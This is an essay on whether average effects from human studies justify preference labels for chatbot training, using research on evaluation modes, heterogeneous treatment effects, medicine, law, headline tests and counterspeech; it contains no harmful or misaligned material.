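Most preference data come from annotators who see two responses together and report which one they prefer. This doesn't show how each annotator would have reacted to either response alone. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in the 1990s that people's joint and separate judgments can conflict. In one experiment, people said how much they would pay for a secondhand music dictionary. Those who saw only one dictionary offered more if it had 10,000 entries and looked new than if it had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. Few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so the number meant little until they had another dictionary to compare it with.

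Hsee called judging options one at a time separate evaluation, and judging them side by side joint evaluation. The invented study used separate evaluation, but a preference pair requires joint evaluation. An admission of uncertainty might seem unremarkable in a reply read alone. Next to a confident reply with the same answer, it could look like a weakness, or it could make the confident reply look careless. Most of the 2,000 readers might pick the confident reply in a direct comparison, which wouldn't contradict the finding that the uncertain one earns more trust when read alone.

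Chatbot users normally see one reply, so separate evaluation is closer to what they experience. In joint evaluation, though, a reader may notice that a reply lacks an important warning only because the other reply includes it. Developers who want to predict reactions in ordinary use should test replies one at a time, while those who want a considered judgment have good reason to show both.

### Adolescents who differ in how social media affects them

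Researchers disagree about how much effects vary in practice. Bryan, Tipton and Yeager (2021) argue that behavioral scientists should expect effects to differ across people and settings, and design studies to measure those differences instead of treating them as a nuisance. Research on social media offers some of the most quoted evidence that people respond differently.

Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, surveyed 63 adolescents aged 14 and 15 by phone, six times a day for a week. Each survey asked how happy they felt and how they had used social media in the past hour. On average, the adolescents were not significantly happier or unhappier after passive use, such as looking at other people's posts. Individually, 46 percent felt better after it, 10 percent felt worse, and 44 percent showed little or no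 difference. (The cutoff was a correlation of 0.10 in either direction.)

These shares describe associations, since nobody assigned the adolescents to use social media. Boredom or a bad mood might lead one person to open Instagram and keep another away from it. The 63 participants completed about 34 surveys each, so the estimate for any individual is rough. Beyens and colleagues also ran six models that allowed the association to vary from person to person. The models covered different platforms, and both whether adolescents used them and for how long. Allowing for variation improved the fit significantly in two of the six models.

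In their commentary *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?*, Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024) object that counting the adolescents in each category describes the sample and not the population. They agree that effects almost always vary, but think researchers should estimate how much and then decide whether the variation is large enough to matter. In the result they use as an example, each extra five minutes of passive Instagram use was associated with an average rise in happiness of 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, and the association varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.24. For 95 percent of adolescents, the association should therefore lie between −0.41 and +0.53.

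By the normal-curve formula, about 40 percent of adolescents would have a negative association, even though the average is positive. Fewer than one in ten thousand would have an association as large as a full point, which Johannes and colleagues use as an example of a change big enough to care about. A hard label based on the average would give the wrong direction for about two in five adolescents, though their associations would usually be trivially small. These figures come from rounded estimates in a small sample, and Johannes and colleagues say a proper analysis should carry the uncertainty through to its results.

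Individual differences may not last, either. In *Changing or stable?* (2024), Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues followed 297 Dutch adolescents through two three-week rounds of surveys six months apart, with the first COVID-19 lockdown in between. The adolescents' general happiness was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.73 between rounds, but the association between their social media use and happiness was much less so, at 0.11. For the associations with self-esteem and closeness to friends, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.05. When the researchers sorted participants by whether their association was positive, negative or negligible, 49 to 68 percent changed category between rounds, depending on the outcome.

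Some of that change could be real. Pouwels and colleagues cite figures showing that Dutch adolescents' face-to-face contact fell from 8 hours a weekday to 2 during the lockdown, while their social media use rose from 3 to 5.5 hours a day. Some of the change is probably noise in the individual estimates. Either way, it would have been a mistake to treat the adolescents who felt worse in the first round as a fixed minority. A developer who finds that some users dislike admissions of uncertainty should check that the same users still dislike them later before calling this a minority preference.

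### Advertisements that move most groups a little

Studies of political persuasion provide the best evidence on the other side. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. From March to November, they randomly assigned people to watch campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked how favorably they viewed the candidate and how they planned to vote.

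On average, an ad moved opinion of the candidate 0.05 points in the intended direction on a five-point scale. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was not significantly different from zero. The researchers checked whether these small averages hid large effects that canceled out, and found little sign that they did. Attack ads worked about as well as promotional ones, and people in closely contested states responded much like people elsewhere. Democrats did respond more to pro-Democratic ads than to pro-Republican ones, but Republicans showed no matching pattern.

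Coppock and colleagues also explain how a false impression of variation could arise. If journals had published only the study's significant results on favorability, readers would have seen one large positive effect and three negative ones, and theorists might have invented reasons for the difference. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects the largest positive estimate from the published paper's "more than 0.5" points to 0.43.

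However, when the researchers divided people by party and by type of state, they could confidently reject the idea that the ads affected favorability equally in every group (p = 0.0002). They could not reject equal effects on vote intention, but the evidence for equal effects there is weaker than it first appeared, because the errata change that p-value from 0.96 to 0.096.

"Small" here also describes the size of the variation, but a hard label keeps only the direction of each effect. Across the experiments, the standard deviation of the true effects on favorability was about 0.07 points, larger than the average of 0.05. If the effects follow a normal curve, roughly a quarter of ads would slightly harm the cause they were meant to help. A campaign can ignore differences that small, but someone who labels every ad as better than no ad would get about a quarter of the labels backwards.

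In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argues that partisans on both sides change their views roughly in parallel when they receive the same information. The book draws on 23 randomized experiments, according to *Alexander Coppock*, a profile by the research network EGAP. In a note to a seminar, Coppock makes the stronger claim that everyone updates in the same direction by about the same amount. Experiments that compare groups can support the first claim better than the second, because Democrats and Republicans could move by the same average amount while some members of each party moved the other way. The problem of the four types of reader would then return within each party.

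The kind of message probably also matters. *Endorsements vs. Information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of both backlash and parallel persuasion in experiments on pandemic public health messages. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect but affected mobilization differently across subgroups.

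None of this research measured trust in a chatbot's wording. The adolescents reported their mood after media use they had chosen themselves, while the viewers judged a candidate after seeing an ad that someone else had chosen. Information about a policy gives most people a reason to shift their views in the same direction. An admission of uncertainty may divide readers, because one may take it as a sign of honesty and another as a sign that the chatbot doesn't know. The evidence on persuasion is therefore a better guide to labels about which facts or arguments to include than to labels about tone.

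### Reasoning and curiosity in chatbot conversations

More direct evidence comes from people rating chatbots. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) analyzed over 7,500 conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which people from 74 countries talked to 21 language models. At the start of each conversation, participants rated two to four responses, each on a 100-point slider. The researchers used an automatic classifier to estimate how likely each response was to show qualities such as reasoning, compassion, curiosity or toxicity. They combined the reasoning and nuance scores because the two rose and fell together.

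Reasoning and nuance predicted high ratings better than anything else they measured. When the classifier's probability was ten percentage points higher, a response had about 11 percent higher odds of receiving the top rating, going by the published coefficient of 1.036. (The paper gives 18 percent, because it takes a tenth of the effect of a 100-point change instead of calculating the effect of a ten-point one.)

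The preference for better-reasoned responses was weaker among people who thought it important that an AI reflect their own values or cultural perspectives. In the model that predicts ratings, the coefficient for reasoning was 0.29 lower for them than for other participants, compared with an overall coefficient of 1.22. The two figures come from separate models, but the gap is small enough that this group almost certainly still preferred better-reasoned responses on average. White participants favored reasoning more strongly than others did, by a similar margin. Labels favoring the better-reasoned response would therefore match the average preference in all of these groups.

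Curious responses, which asked follow-up questions or sought clarification, received slightly lower ratings overall (a coefficient of −0.16). Among people who wanted AI to reflect their values, the coefficient was 0.22 higher than among the rest. That difference is larger than the overall effect, so this group's average dislike of curious responses may have been close to zero. A rule against follow-up questions would have much weaker support among them.

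The result can also depend on how a developer turns ratings into labels. More toxic responses received lower ratings on average but were more likely to be the top-rated response in their set, mainly in conversations about controversial topics. Curious responses showed the same pattern. For toxic responses, this may be because a few users rate them highest while many others rate them very low. Consistent with this, people whose own prompts were more toxic gave toxic responses higher ratings. A developer who chose the top-rated response in each set could therefore end up with the opposite rule from one who compared average ratings in the same data.

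The study did not randomly vary these qualities, so well-reasoned responses may also have been longer or more accurate, and people may have been rewarding length or accuracy. Its comparisons are between groups, so they don't show how many individuals prefer less reasoning. PRISM could provide only a little evidence about that, because its 1,394 participants had fewer than six conversations each.

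## When the average is enough to choose for a stranger

Up to 40 percent of the readers in the invented study might trust only the confident reply, and nobody can identify them. The developer still has to train the model to word its answers one way or the other. When the user is a stranger, there is a good argument for choosing the wording with the better average, even if 40 percent of readers really do trust only the confident reply.

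### The argument from expected benefit

The argument needs four conditions:

1. The user is exchangeable with the people in the study, meaning that the developer has no more reason to expect a particular reaction from this user than from a participant picked at random.
2. The developer knows nothing else about the user that would help predict the reaction.
3. The outcome in the study measures what matters.
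4. Gains and losses add up, so one reader's gain makes up for another reader's equal loss.

Let $Y_u$ be 1 if the user would trust the uncertain reply and 0 if not, and let $Y_c$ be the same for the confident reply. The expected gain from choosing the uncertain reply is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_u - Y_c] = \mathbb{E}[Y_u] - \mathbb{E}[Y_c] = 0.60 - 0.50 = 0.10$$

The first step works no matter how a person's two reactions are related, because the mean of a difference always equals the difference of the means. The first two conditions let the developer take the shares from the study, and the other two make the expected number of trusting readers the right thing to maximize.

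Suppose 10,000 strangers each ask a question, and the developer gives a share $q$ of them the uncertain reply. The expected number who trust what they read is $5{,}000 + 1{,}000q$, which is highest when everyone gets the uncertain reply. Splitting the replies 60 to 40, to match the study, would lower that number from 6,000 to 5,600.

Guessing what kind of person the stranger is doesn't help either. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, make this point about doctors who lack a fact about a patient. Suppose again that half of all readers know the subject of the question, and that only they trust the uncertain reply more. A developer who can't tell which kind of reader is asking has to average over both, which gives the original 60 and 50 percent. A developer who can tell would give the uncertain reply to readers who know the subject and the confident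 reply to the rest. Then 90 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second would trust what they read, or 65 percent of all readers.

### Mueller and Pearl against Dawid and Senn

Some researchers think a decision should also depend on how many people it harms. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a trial in which 10 percent of patients die with a drug and 10 percent die without it. The drug might have no effect on anyone, or it might save 10 percent of patients and kill another 10 percent. If it also relieved pain, they argue, everyone would want the first kind of drug, but the second kind would scare many people away. Yet a patient who knows nothing more has a 10 percent risk of death with or without the drug, so refusing the second kind would mean giving up the pain relief without becoming any safer.

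Their main example is a hypothetical drug for a deadly disease. In a trial, 49 percent of each sex survive with the drug and 21 percent without it. In a later survey of people who could choose for themselves, 70 percent of each sex take the drug. The survival rate among these men is 70 percent whether or not they take it. Among the women, it is 27 percent for those who take it and 70 percent for those who don't.

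Together, the trial and the survey show how many people the drug would save and how many it would kill, which the trial alone can't. In the survey, 70 percent of men chose the drug and 70 percent of those men survived, so 49 percent of all men both chose it and survived. In the trial, which assigned the drug at random, 49 percent of the men who were given it survived. The men who would have avoided the drug must therefore all die if they take it. Without it, 70 percent of them live. They make up 30 percent of men, so 21 percent of all men would survive without the drug but die with it. By similar reasoning, the drug would save 49 percent of men. Among women, it would save 28 percent and kill nobody.

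Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". Suppose a doctor must treat a man without knowing whether he would have chosen the drug. The doctor takes "first, do no harm" seriously and gives a death that the drug causes three times the weight of a death that it prevents. The result is $0.49 - 3 \times 0.21 = -0.14$, so the doctor withholds the drug. A doctor who goes by the average gives it, because 49 percent is more than 21 percent. Of 1,000 such men, 490 survive under the second doctor and 210 under the first. (The factor of three is Dawid and Senn's choice. They say Mueller and Pearl had used a factor of two in an earlier argument with other numbers, and with that factor the first doctor would treat these men too.)

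Mueller and Pearl assume that each patient has one fixed outcome with the drug and one without it, and that these outcomes don't depend on whether the patient chose the drug or was randomly assigned it. They also assume that the trial and the survey drew on the same population. Dawid and Senn doubt that the outcome of a treatment the patient didn't receive is real, and they find it highly implausible that two such datasets would match. Dawid and Senn's own rule requires the trial's participants to resemble the patient. They admit that this is seldom literally true, but think the direction of an average effect may still hold for the patient. Their rule also counts every survivor equally, whether or not the drug saved them.

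If the aim is to save as many lives as possible, Dawid and Senn are right, because every other rule using the same information saves fewer. But it is still useful to know that the drug would kill 21 percent of the men. If the doctor asked each man whether he wanted the drug and followed his answer, those men would live, and survival would rise from 49 to 70 percent. Both sides accept this. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, prove that the two approaches detect harm in the same cases once both use the patient's own intention. Among men who would avoid the drug, the ordinary average effect is already a 70-point drop in survival.

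The same calculation applies to the invented study. If the developer knew how every reader would react to both replies, it could give each reader a reply they trust whenever there is one. The share of trusting readers would rise from 0.60 to $0.60 + L$, where $L$ is the share who trust only the confident reply. $L$ doesn't affect which reply is better for a stranger, but it is the most the developer could gain by learning more about users. If $L$ is 0.40, every reader could get a reply they trust.

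### Extra weight for harm

A developer might still feel that losing a satisfied reader's trust is worse than failing to win over a dissatisfied one. Suppose that 30 percent of readers would trust only the uncertain reply and 20 percent only the confident one, as they would if the two reactions were independent. If the model now gives confident replies and each loss counts double, switching to uncertain replies scores $0.30 - 2 \times 0.20 = -0.10$, so the developer keeps the confident wording. But if the model had started with uncertain replies, switching to confident ones would score $0.20 - 2 \times 0.30 = -0.40$, so the developer would keep the uncertain wording. In both cases the rule favors the wording the model already uses. Neither response in a preference pair has that status, so the rule can't produce a label until the developer names one of them as the status quo.

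Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, give a starker example. A player has to fire a gun at their own head, and can switch from a gun with one bullet in six chambers to a gun with one bullet in seven. If the two spins are independent, switching saves the player's life with probability 6/42 and causes their death with probability 5/42. If causing a death counts twice as much as preventing one, the player should keep the more dangerous gun, which is absurd.

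Most recently, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) defended such weights in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They prove that a person who weighs harm more heavily can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if their preferences cover what would have happened as well as what did. They also apply the roulette numbers to a bail hearing. In their example, demanding cash bail, which may keep people in jail until trial, prevents a new arrest for 14 percent of defendants and causes one for 12 percent. A judge might reasonably release them all, because harm through state coercion seems worse than a failure to prevent crime.

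The proof answers the charge that the weights are incoherent, but the bail example gives them weaker support. Jail is a burden in itself, and a judge who counted it as a harm could reach the same decision without asking what would have happened otherwise. Koch and colleagues also explain why the weights are hard to use. With these weights, the value of a decision generally depends on how each person would react to both options, which an experiment can't reveal. Additive weights are the exception, and they are in effect the fourth condition above.

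Comparing options by counting winners and losers can also rank them in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three hypothetical options for patients with latent tuberculosis. At least half of the patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds would do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. All three options average 3.5 on a scale that ranks the possible outcomes from 1 to 6. Labels that follow the average on a single outcome never form a circle like this, but labels that follow the majority in each pair can. A Bradley–Terry model can't represent such a circle because it gives each option a single score.

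### Average effects in medicine

Doctors have argued about this step for decades, because they treat individual patients using clinical trials that report averages. Kravitz, Duan and Braslow (2004), in *Evidence-Based Medicine, Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects, and the Trouble with Averages*, warned that an average can hide large benefits for some patients, little benefit for many and harm for a few. They traced this variation to differences in patients' risk of disease, response to treatment and vulnerability to side effects, and in how much patients care about each outcome.

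In 2020, an American expert panel published the PATH Statement, guidance on predicting treatment effects for individual patients. For treatments that work on average, the panel recommended that researchers first predict each patient's risk of the bad outcome from several characteristics, then compare the treatment's benefit at different levels of risk. This matters because a drug that halves everyone's risk lowers a 20 percent risk by ten points but a 2 percent risk by only one, which may not be worth the side effects. The panel was more wary of models that predict the effect itself from many characteristics, because they easily fit chance patterns in the data.

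Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that cited the guidance and modeled trial data. They judged that 24 had found credible variation large enough to change treatment. In 19 of those, the treatment worked overall, but the models predicted that 5 to 67 percent of patients would get no benefit or possibly net harm. In one trial of cancer patients, the blood thinner apixaban roughly halved the rate of blood clots overall, but the two-thirds of patients at lowest risk had more bleeding and no fewer clots.

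These reports came from researchers who were looking for variation, so the 24 don't show how common it is in trials generally. The results also supported the panel's warning. Selby and colleagues found 87 percent of the claims from risk models credible, but only 32 percent of those from models that predicted the effect directly. Two teams applied the same kind of algorithm to data from the same blood pressure trials, and only one found that the effect varied.

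*On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression*, a meta-analysis, found the published data compatible with nearly the same effect in everyone, though it couldn't rule out large differences. It concludes that the average remains the best estimate for an individual until someone shows in advance which groups benefit. But even if a treatment has the same effect on everyone, the right choice may differ between patients. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, a review of trials, points out that patients weigh benefits, harms and costs differently. Likewise, two readers whose trust rises by the same amount may differ in how much they mind a longer, more hesitant answer.

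### Average effects in court

Courts face a harder version of the problem, because they have to decide what happened to one person. In *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014) distinguish framework evidence, which describes general research findings, from diagnostic evidence, which applies those findings to the case at hand. They argue that judges should assess each type by its own standards. Diagnostic evidence needs a sound framework, but it may be impossible to apply even a sound framework to an individual.

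Psychologists know a lot about what makes eyewitness identifications go wrong, such as the sight of a weapon, but nearly all agree that the research can't show whether a particular witness is mistaken. In 2009, a federal court in Alabama accordingly let an expert explain the research to the jury but not discuss the witnesses. Other courts have disagreed. A North Carolina appeals court, for example, upheld the exclusion of an expert partly because he had not interviewed the witnesses.

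A similar distinction applies in lawsuits over toxic chemicals. According to *Differential Etiology*, an article on such cases, the plaintiff must first prove, usually with studies of groups, that a substance can cause the injury, and then separately prove that it caused the plaintiff's own injury.

In these terms, the invented study is framework evidence. Treating a label as a fact about what one user prefers would require diagnostic evidence, which the study can't supply. But the law's caution concerns verdicts about individuals, and a developer has to pick a wording before anyone asks. That choice is closer to deciding whether to evacuate a town based on storm models, which Faigman and colleagues compare to framework evidence. Officials use these models even though none can predict a storm's path with certainty.

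### What a chatbot knows and can ask

Once people use the model, the second condition, that nothing more is known about the reader, fails first. The 2,000 readers were anonymous, but a chatbot always has the user's message. If someone writes "I inspect restaurants for a living, just give me the number," the average over all readers is no longer the best guide to how that person will react.

A prompt may show that a user is an expert without showing how that user feels about an admission of uncertainty. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026), a paper on personal assistants, similarly notes that a calendar can show a scheduling conflict but little about the user's motivation. The record of effect models in medicine is also a reason not to sort users into types on little evidence. The safest information is what users say outright about the answers they want.

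Unlike a printed leaflet, a chatbot can also ask whether a reader knows the subject. In the invented example, knowing this raises the share of readers who trust the reply from 60 to 65 percent. If trust is what matters, asking is worthwhile only if the question bothers the average user less than a twentieth as much as a trusted reply benefits them. It probably isn't worthwhile when the user has a single question about cooked rice, especially since the raters in Kyrychenko and colleagues' data slightly disliked responses that asked things. But the answer to one question at the start could be used for hundreds of later replies.

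A drug does the most good for patients at high risk, which medicine estimates with risk models. Similarly, an admission of uncertainty probably does the most good when the answer is likely to be wrong. The developer can estimate how often the model is wrong about drug doses or tax deadlines without knowing anything about the user.

### One choice for millions of people

A single user may do worse than average, but if the estimated average is right, the total across millions of users will be very close to what we would expect from it. If the estimate is wrong, the mistake affects all of them.

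Scale also makes the fourth condition harder to meet, because the same person may receive hundreds of replies. Take the case where 30 percent of reactions favor the uncertain wording and 20 percent favor the confident one. If a user's reaction depends on the moment, each user will trust about ten more replies in every hundred, and nearly everyone benefits. If it depends on a lasting trait, 30 percent of users will trust all hundred replies only because of the uncertain wording, and 20 percent will distrust all hundred because of it. The total increase in trust is the same, but the second group is worse off.

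Gelman and Mikhaeil draw the same contrast between Russian roulette, where the spin decides who dies, and a choice between two imperfect snakebite antidotes. Each antidote fails in people with a different genetic condition, so switching antidotes sacrifices particular people. Gelman and Mikhaeil think giving extra weight to harm makes more sense in the antidote case. For a chatbot, a simpler remedy is to let users change the wording. People who dislike admissions of uncertainty then see only a few replies that lower their trust, instead of hundreds, and the developer can keep the default that suits most strangers.

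### Unequal harms

Some harms are much worse than a loss of trust. Expected benefit can handle them without any special weight for harm, but only if the study measured them. Suppose that one reader in 1,000 who sees an uncertain reply about chest pain waits too long to call an ambulance, and that this is 200 times as bad as a trusted reply is good. The average benefit of the uncertain wording is then

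$$0.10 - 0.001 \times 200 = -0.10$$

and the label should point the other way. With 1,000 readers per reply, the study would have had a 37 percent chance of seeing no such case at all. Even a large and accurate effect on trust is therefore a poor basis for labels on medical emergencies, unless the developer has separate evidence about rare harms.

### Labels that hold as defaults

Average effects can still justify a default label, which is weaker than an unqualified best-choice claim. A default label marks the response that a model should give unless something about the user or the situation favors the other one.

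The label on the cooked-rice question is justified as a default when the user has given no hint of what they want, the answer is actually uncertain, and the model is right often enough for extra trust to help. Meta's labels for advertisements are also justified, given Meta's goal, because the total number of clicks doesn't depend on which viewers click.

An average effect doesn't justify the label for the restaurant inspector, because the prompt already contains better evidence than the study. It doesn't justify the label for chest pain until someone has measured the rare harms. *CultureLLM*'s answer on whether men make better political leaders has no such effect to support it, because a survey of opinions doesn't measure one. It is also unclear whether one user's satisfaction at hearing an opinion they share makes up for another's dismay.

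In the invented data, all 10,000 pairs carry the same label, and nothing shows that it was only a default. A developer who intends it as a default should at least remove the prompts where the user has asked for a plain answer or where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

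## Whether the finding holds for new prompts and new wording

All 2,000 readers in the invented study saw one of two wordings of an answer to the same question. The developer's pairs contain 10,000 different questions, and the admission of uncertainty is worded differently in nearly all of them. Even as defaults, the labels are justified only if the finding holds for texts that nobody tested.

### A sample of one pair of replies

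Researchers account for the choice of readers in a study's margin of error, but many don't account for the choice of texts, even though a different question or a different way of admitting uncertainty would also change the result. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized experimenters for testing a few words and drawing conclusions about the whole language without accounting for their choice of words. The remedy is stimulus sampling, which means testing many texts drawn from the range the conclusion is supposed to cover.

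Let $s$ be the part of the standard error that comes from the choice of readers, $\omega$ the standard deviation of the true effect from one pair of replies to the next, and $k$ the number of pairs in the study. The standard error for texts of this kind in general is then

$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{\omega^2}{k}}$$

In the invented study, $s$ is 2.2 percentage points and $k$ is 1. Suppose $\omega$ is eight points. The standard error then rises to 8.3 points, and the 95 percent interval around the ten-point effect widens from about 6 to 14 points to about −6 to 26. Having a million people read the same two replies would barely reduce the standard error, because it can't fall below eight points. If the researchers had instead spread the original 2,000 readers over 50 pairs of replies, the standard error would have been about 2.5 points.

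The narrow interval is correct for the two replies in the study, but the labels are about other replies. A study with one pair contains no information about $\omega$, so the developer can't calculate how wide the interval should be, and the eight points used here are a guess.

A precise average wouldn't guarantee that every label is correct either. If the average effect over all such prompts is ten points, with a standard deviation of eight, a normal distribution puts the effect below zero for about 11 percent of pairs. More than 1,000 of the 10,000 labels would then be wrong for the average reader of those pairs, even before accounting for differences between readers.

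### Question headlines on Upworthy

Few studies test enough texts to reveal this spread, but Upworthy, an American website known for its emotional headlines, did so as part of its business. Between January 2013 and April 2015, it randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. Researchers can now use its archive of 32,487 tests.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) used the archive in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* to test whether a language model's predictions could replace human readers. They dropped tests with a known fault in the randomization and headlines with fewer than 100 views, then kept the two most-viewed headlines from each remaining test. That left 3,603 pairs, with a median of 3,178 views per headline. In 417 of them, exactly one headline was a question. The mean difference in click rate across those 417 pairs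 is the average effect of using the kind of question that Upworthy's writers wrote.

Questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points, or about one fewer click in every 860 views. Persson and colleagues calculated the standard error, 0.024 points, from the differences between tests, so it already allows for variation between texts. The effect is nearly five standard errors from zero, which is stronger evidence than most developers will have for a rule about wording.

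It is still a poor guide to a single pair. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tests, so we can work backwards:

$$0.024 \times \sqrt{417} \approx 0.49$$

The measured effect therefore varied from test to test with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, four times the average effect. If the differences follow a normal curve, the headline without a question won in about 59 percent of the tests ($\Phi(0.116/0.49)$). A developer who marked that headline as chosen in all 417 pairs would disagree with the measured winner in about 170 of them.

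Some of those disagreements are noise, since a few thousand views often aren't enough to tell which of two headlines is better. Assuming a typical click rate of 1 percent, chance alone would give the difference in click rates between two equally good headlines a standard deviation of about 0.25 percentage points. Correcting for this noise raises the 59 percent to about 61 percent.

A model's predictions might identify the exceptions, but a study by Persson and colleagues doesn't settle this. Its estimates are for the average effect over 417 tests, so they don't show how often the model picked the winner of an individual test. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini predict each headline's click rate ten times and averaged the answers. These predictions got the direction of the average effect right but recovered only 39 percent of its size. The researchers then calibrated them, using human data to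 convert each prediction, along with facts such as headline length, into an expected click rate. A linear calibration recovered 48 percent of the effect, and two more flexible methods recovered 62 and 68 percent. Persson and colleagues write that flexible calibration "closes the gap", because chance could explain the remaining difference, but the estimates are also compatible with a real shortfall of a third or more.

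Calibration depends on two assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that once we know the model's prediction and the other recorded facts, knowing whether the headline is a question doesn't help predict its clicks. Comparability means that the relation between predictions and clicks is the same in the new cases as in the old ones. Researchers can check surrogacy on past experiments, but a calibration that passes there can still fail on a new kind of change, so Persson and colleagues consider human tests indispensable for anything novel. A current model might predict better than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but it would need the same checks.

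One of their results gives more reason to expect an average effect to hold on new data. They calibrated the predictions on the earliest 333 question tests and applied them to the last 84. Click rates had shifted over time, but the estimated effect was off by at most 0.013 percentage points. A general rise or fall in clicks affects both headlines in a pair and cancels out of the difference, so an average effect can remain useful after the click rates used to estimate it are out of date.

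### What else changes when a reply admits uncertainty

Suppose the uncertain reply in the invented study included the sentence "I'm not certain, because it depends on how quickly you cooled the rice." That sentence makes the reply longer, puts it in the first person, and tells the reader something useful about food safety. Readers may have trusted the reply for any of these reasons, and the experiment measured only the combined effect. If readers trusted the reply because of the useful fact, the study does not support a label on a reply that just adds "I may be wrong."

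When a model writes the pairs, it adds its own links between traits, so asking for one trait also changes others. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured the size of these side effects in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*. From 125 papers on conversational agents, they collected 13 traits that developers often request in prompts, such as friendly, professional, empathetic and curious. Eight models replied to the same messages with and without an instruction to show one of the traits, at roughly the same length. Another model then judged which of the two replies showed more of each trait.

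Instructions also changed traits they did not name. If they had not, the styled reply would have won about half of the comparisons on the other 12 traits. Its win rate on those traits differed from 50 percent by an average of 16.6 points, and by at least 10 points for 59.1 percent of the combinations of a requested trait and another trait.

Some of these shifts are unsurprising, because a reply that sounds expert will usually sound informative too. Others would be unwelcome. In everyday conversation, asking for friendliness made six of the eight models less professional. With Llama 3.1-8B, the friendly reply won only 37.6 percent of the comparisons on professionalism. Cho and colleagues tried to repair such losses with extra instructions, adjustments to the model's internal activations, DPO and ordinary fine-tuning. These methods often moved the affected trait in the right direction but weakened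 the requested one. A model did all the judging, so human readers might notice smaller or different shifts.

They didn't test admissions of uncertainty, but there is no obvious reason why an instruction to admit uncertainty would change fewer other features of a reply. A developer who asks a model for one uncertain reply and one confident reply will probably get pairs that also differ in warmth or professionalism. Training then rewards whatever separates the chosen replies from the rejected ones. To limit this, the developer can start from a single reply and add or remove only the admission. Some of the edited replies will be stilted, and some answers express uncertainty in every sentence, which leaves no separate admission to add or remove. In those cases it helps to collect uncertain replies in many styles, so that they don't all differ from the confident replies in the same other ways.

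### Counterspeech from 2021 to 2026

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges a hateful post without removing it. Researchers have tested similar messages on real users several times, so we can check whether one finding about wording holds for new texts and settings.

In 2021, Hangartner and colleagues published an experiment with 1,350 Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages. Replies that appealed to empathy raised deletions of the original post by 0.2 standard deviations. They also reduced later xenophobic posts. According to the Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, that reduction was about a third. Replies that used humor or warned of consequences had no consistent effect. A developer could reasonably have concluded that an empathetic reply should be labeled as the chosen response and a warning as the rejected one.

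Several of the same researchers ran a follow-up the next winter, reported in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025). They tested three kinds of message that asked users to consider how their target felt. Together, these raised the share of users who deleted their post from 5.1 to 8.7 percent, but this time the fall in later xenophobic posts was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected messages that relayed the experience of a friend in the targeted group to work best. Messages that reminded users of the last time someone attacked them did slightly better, though the difference could be chance.

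By the summer of 2024, the effect on deletions had reversed. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) modeled their standard messages on the earlier research and sent them to users of the same platform, by then called X. Of the users who received no reply, 7.1 percent deleted their hateful post, compared with 3.9 percent of those who received a standard appeal to empathy and 3.7 percent of those who received one that the language model Llama 3 had written for their post. Only the standard warnings significantly reduced later hateful posts, by about one per user over two weeks, from an average of nine. Warnings that Llama 3 tailored to the post did worse than the standard ones.

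Each of these results is fairly weak on its own, because the experiment involved many comparisons and most of the p-values were between 0.02 and 0.06. But the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance in which users were selected. After adjustment for differences between users, the standard empathy messages lowered deletions by 2.6 points, while the messages of Gennaro and colleagues had raised them by 3.6. The difference between the two effects is more than three times its standard error.

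In a July 2026 study, *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues had nearly 4,800 crowdworkers rate replies to toxic Reddit comments. One version of their model tailored its replies to the preceding conversation and the user's earlier comments. Raters who saw only the comment and the reply found these replies more suitable than generic ones and more likely to persuade the commenter. Versions with additional training on counterspeech or Reddit conversations did worse than the generic version.

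*Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) reviews 90 papers and describes counterspeech by who speaks, how, to whom and for what purpose. The experiments differ on most of these points.

| Research | Who reacted | Texts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gennaro and colleagues | Authors of xenophobic posts, 2021–22 | Short messages written by people | Deletion, later posts, other users' likes |
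| Bär and colleagues | Authors of hateful posts, 2024 | Five standard messages per strategy, or a new one for each user | Deletion, later hateful posts, change in toxicity |
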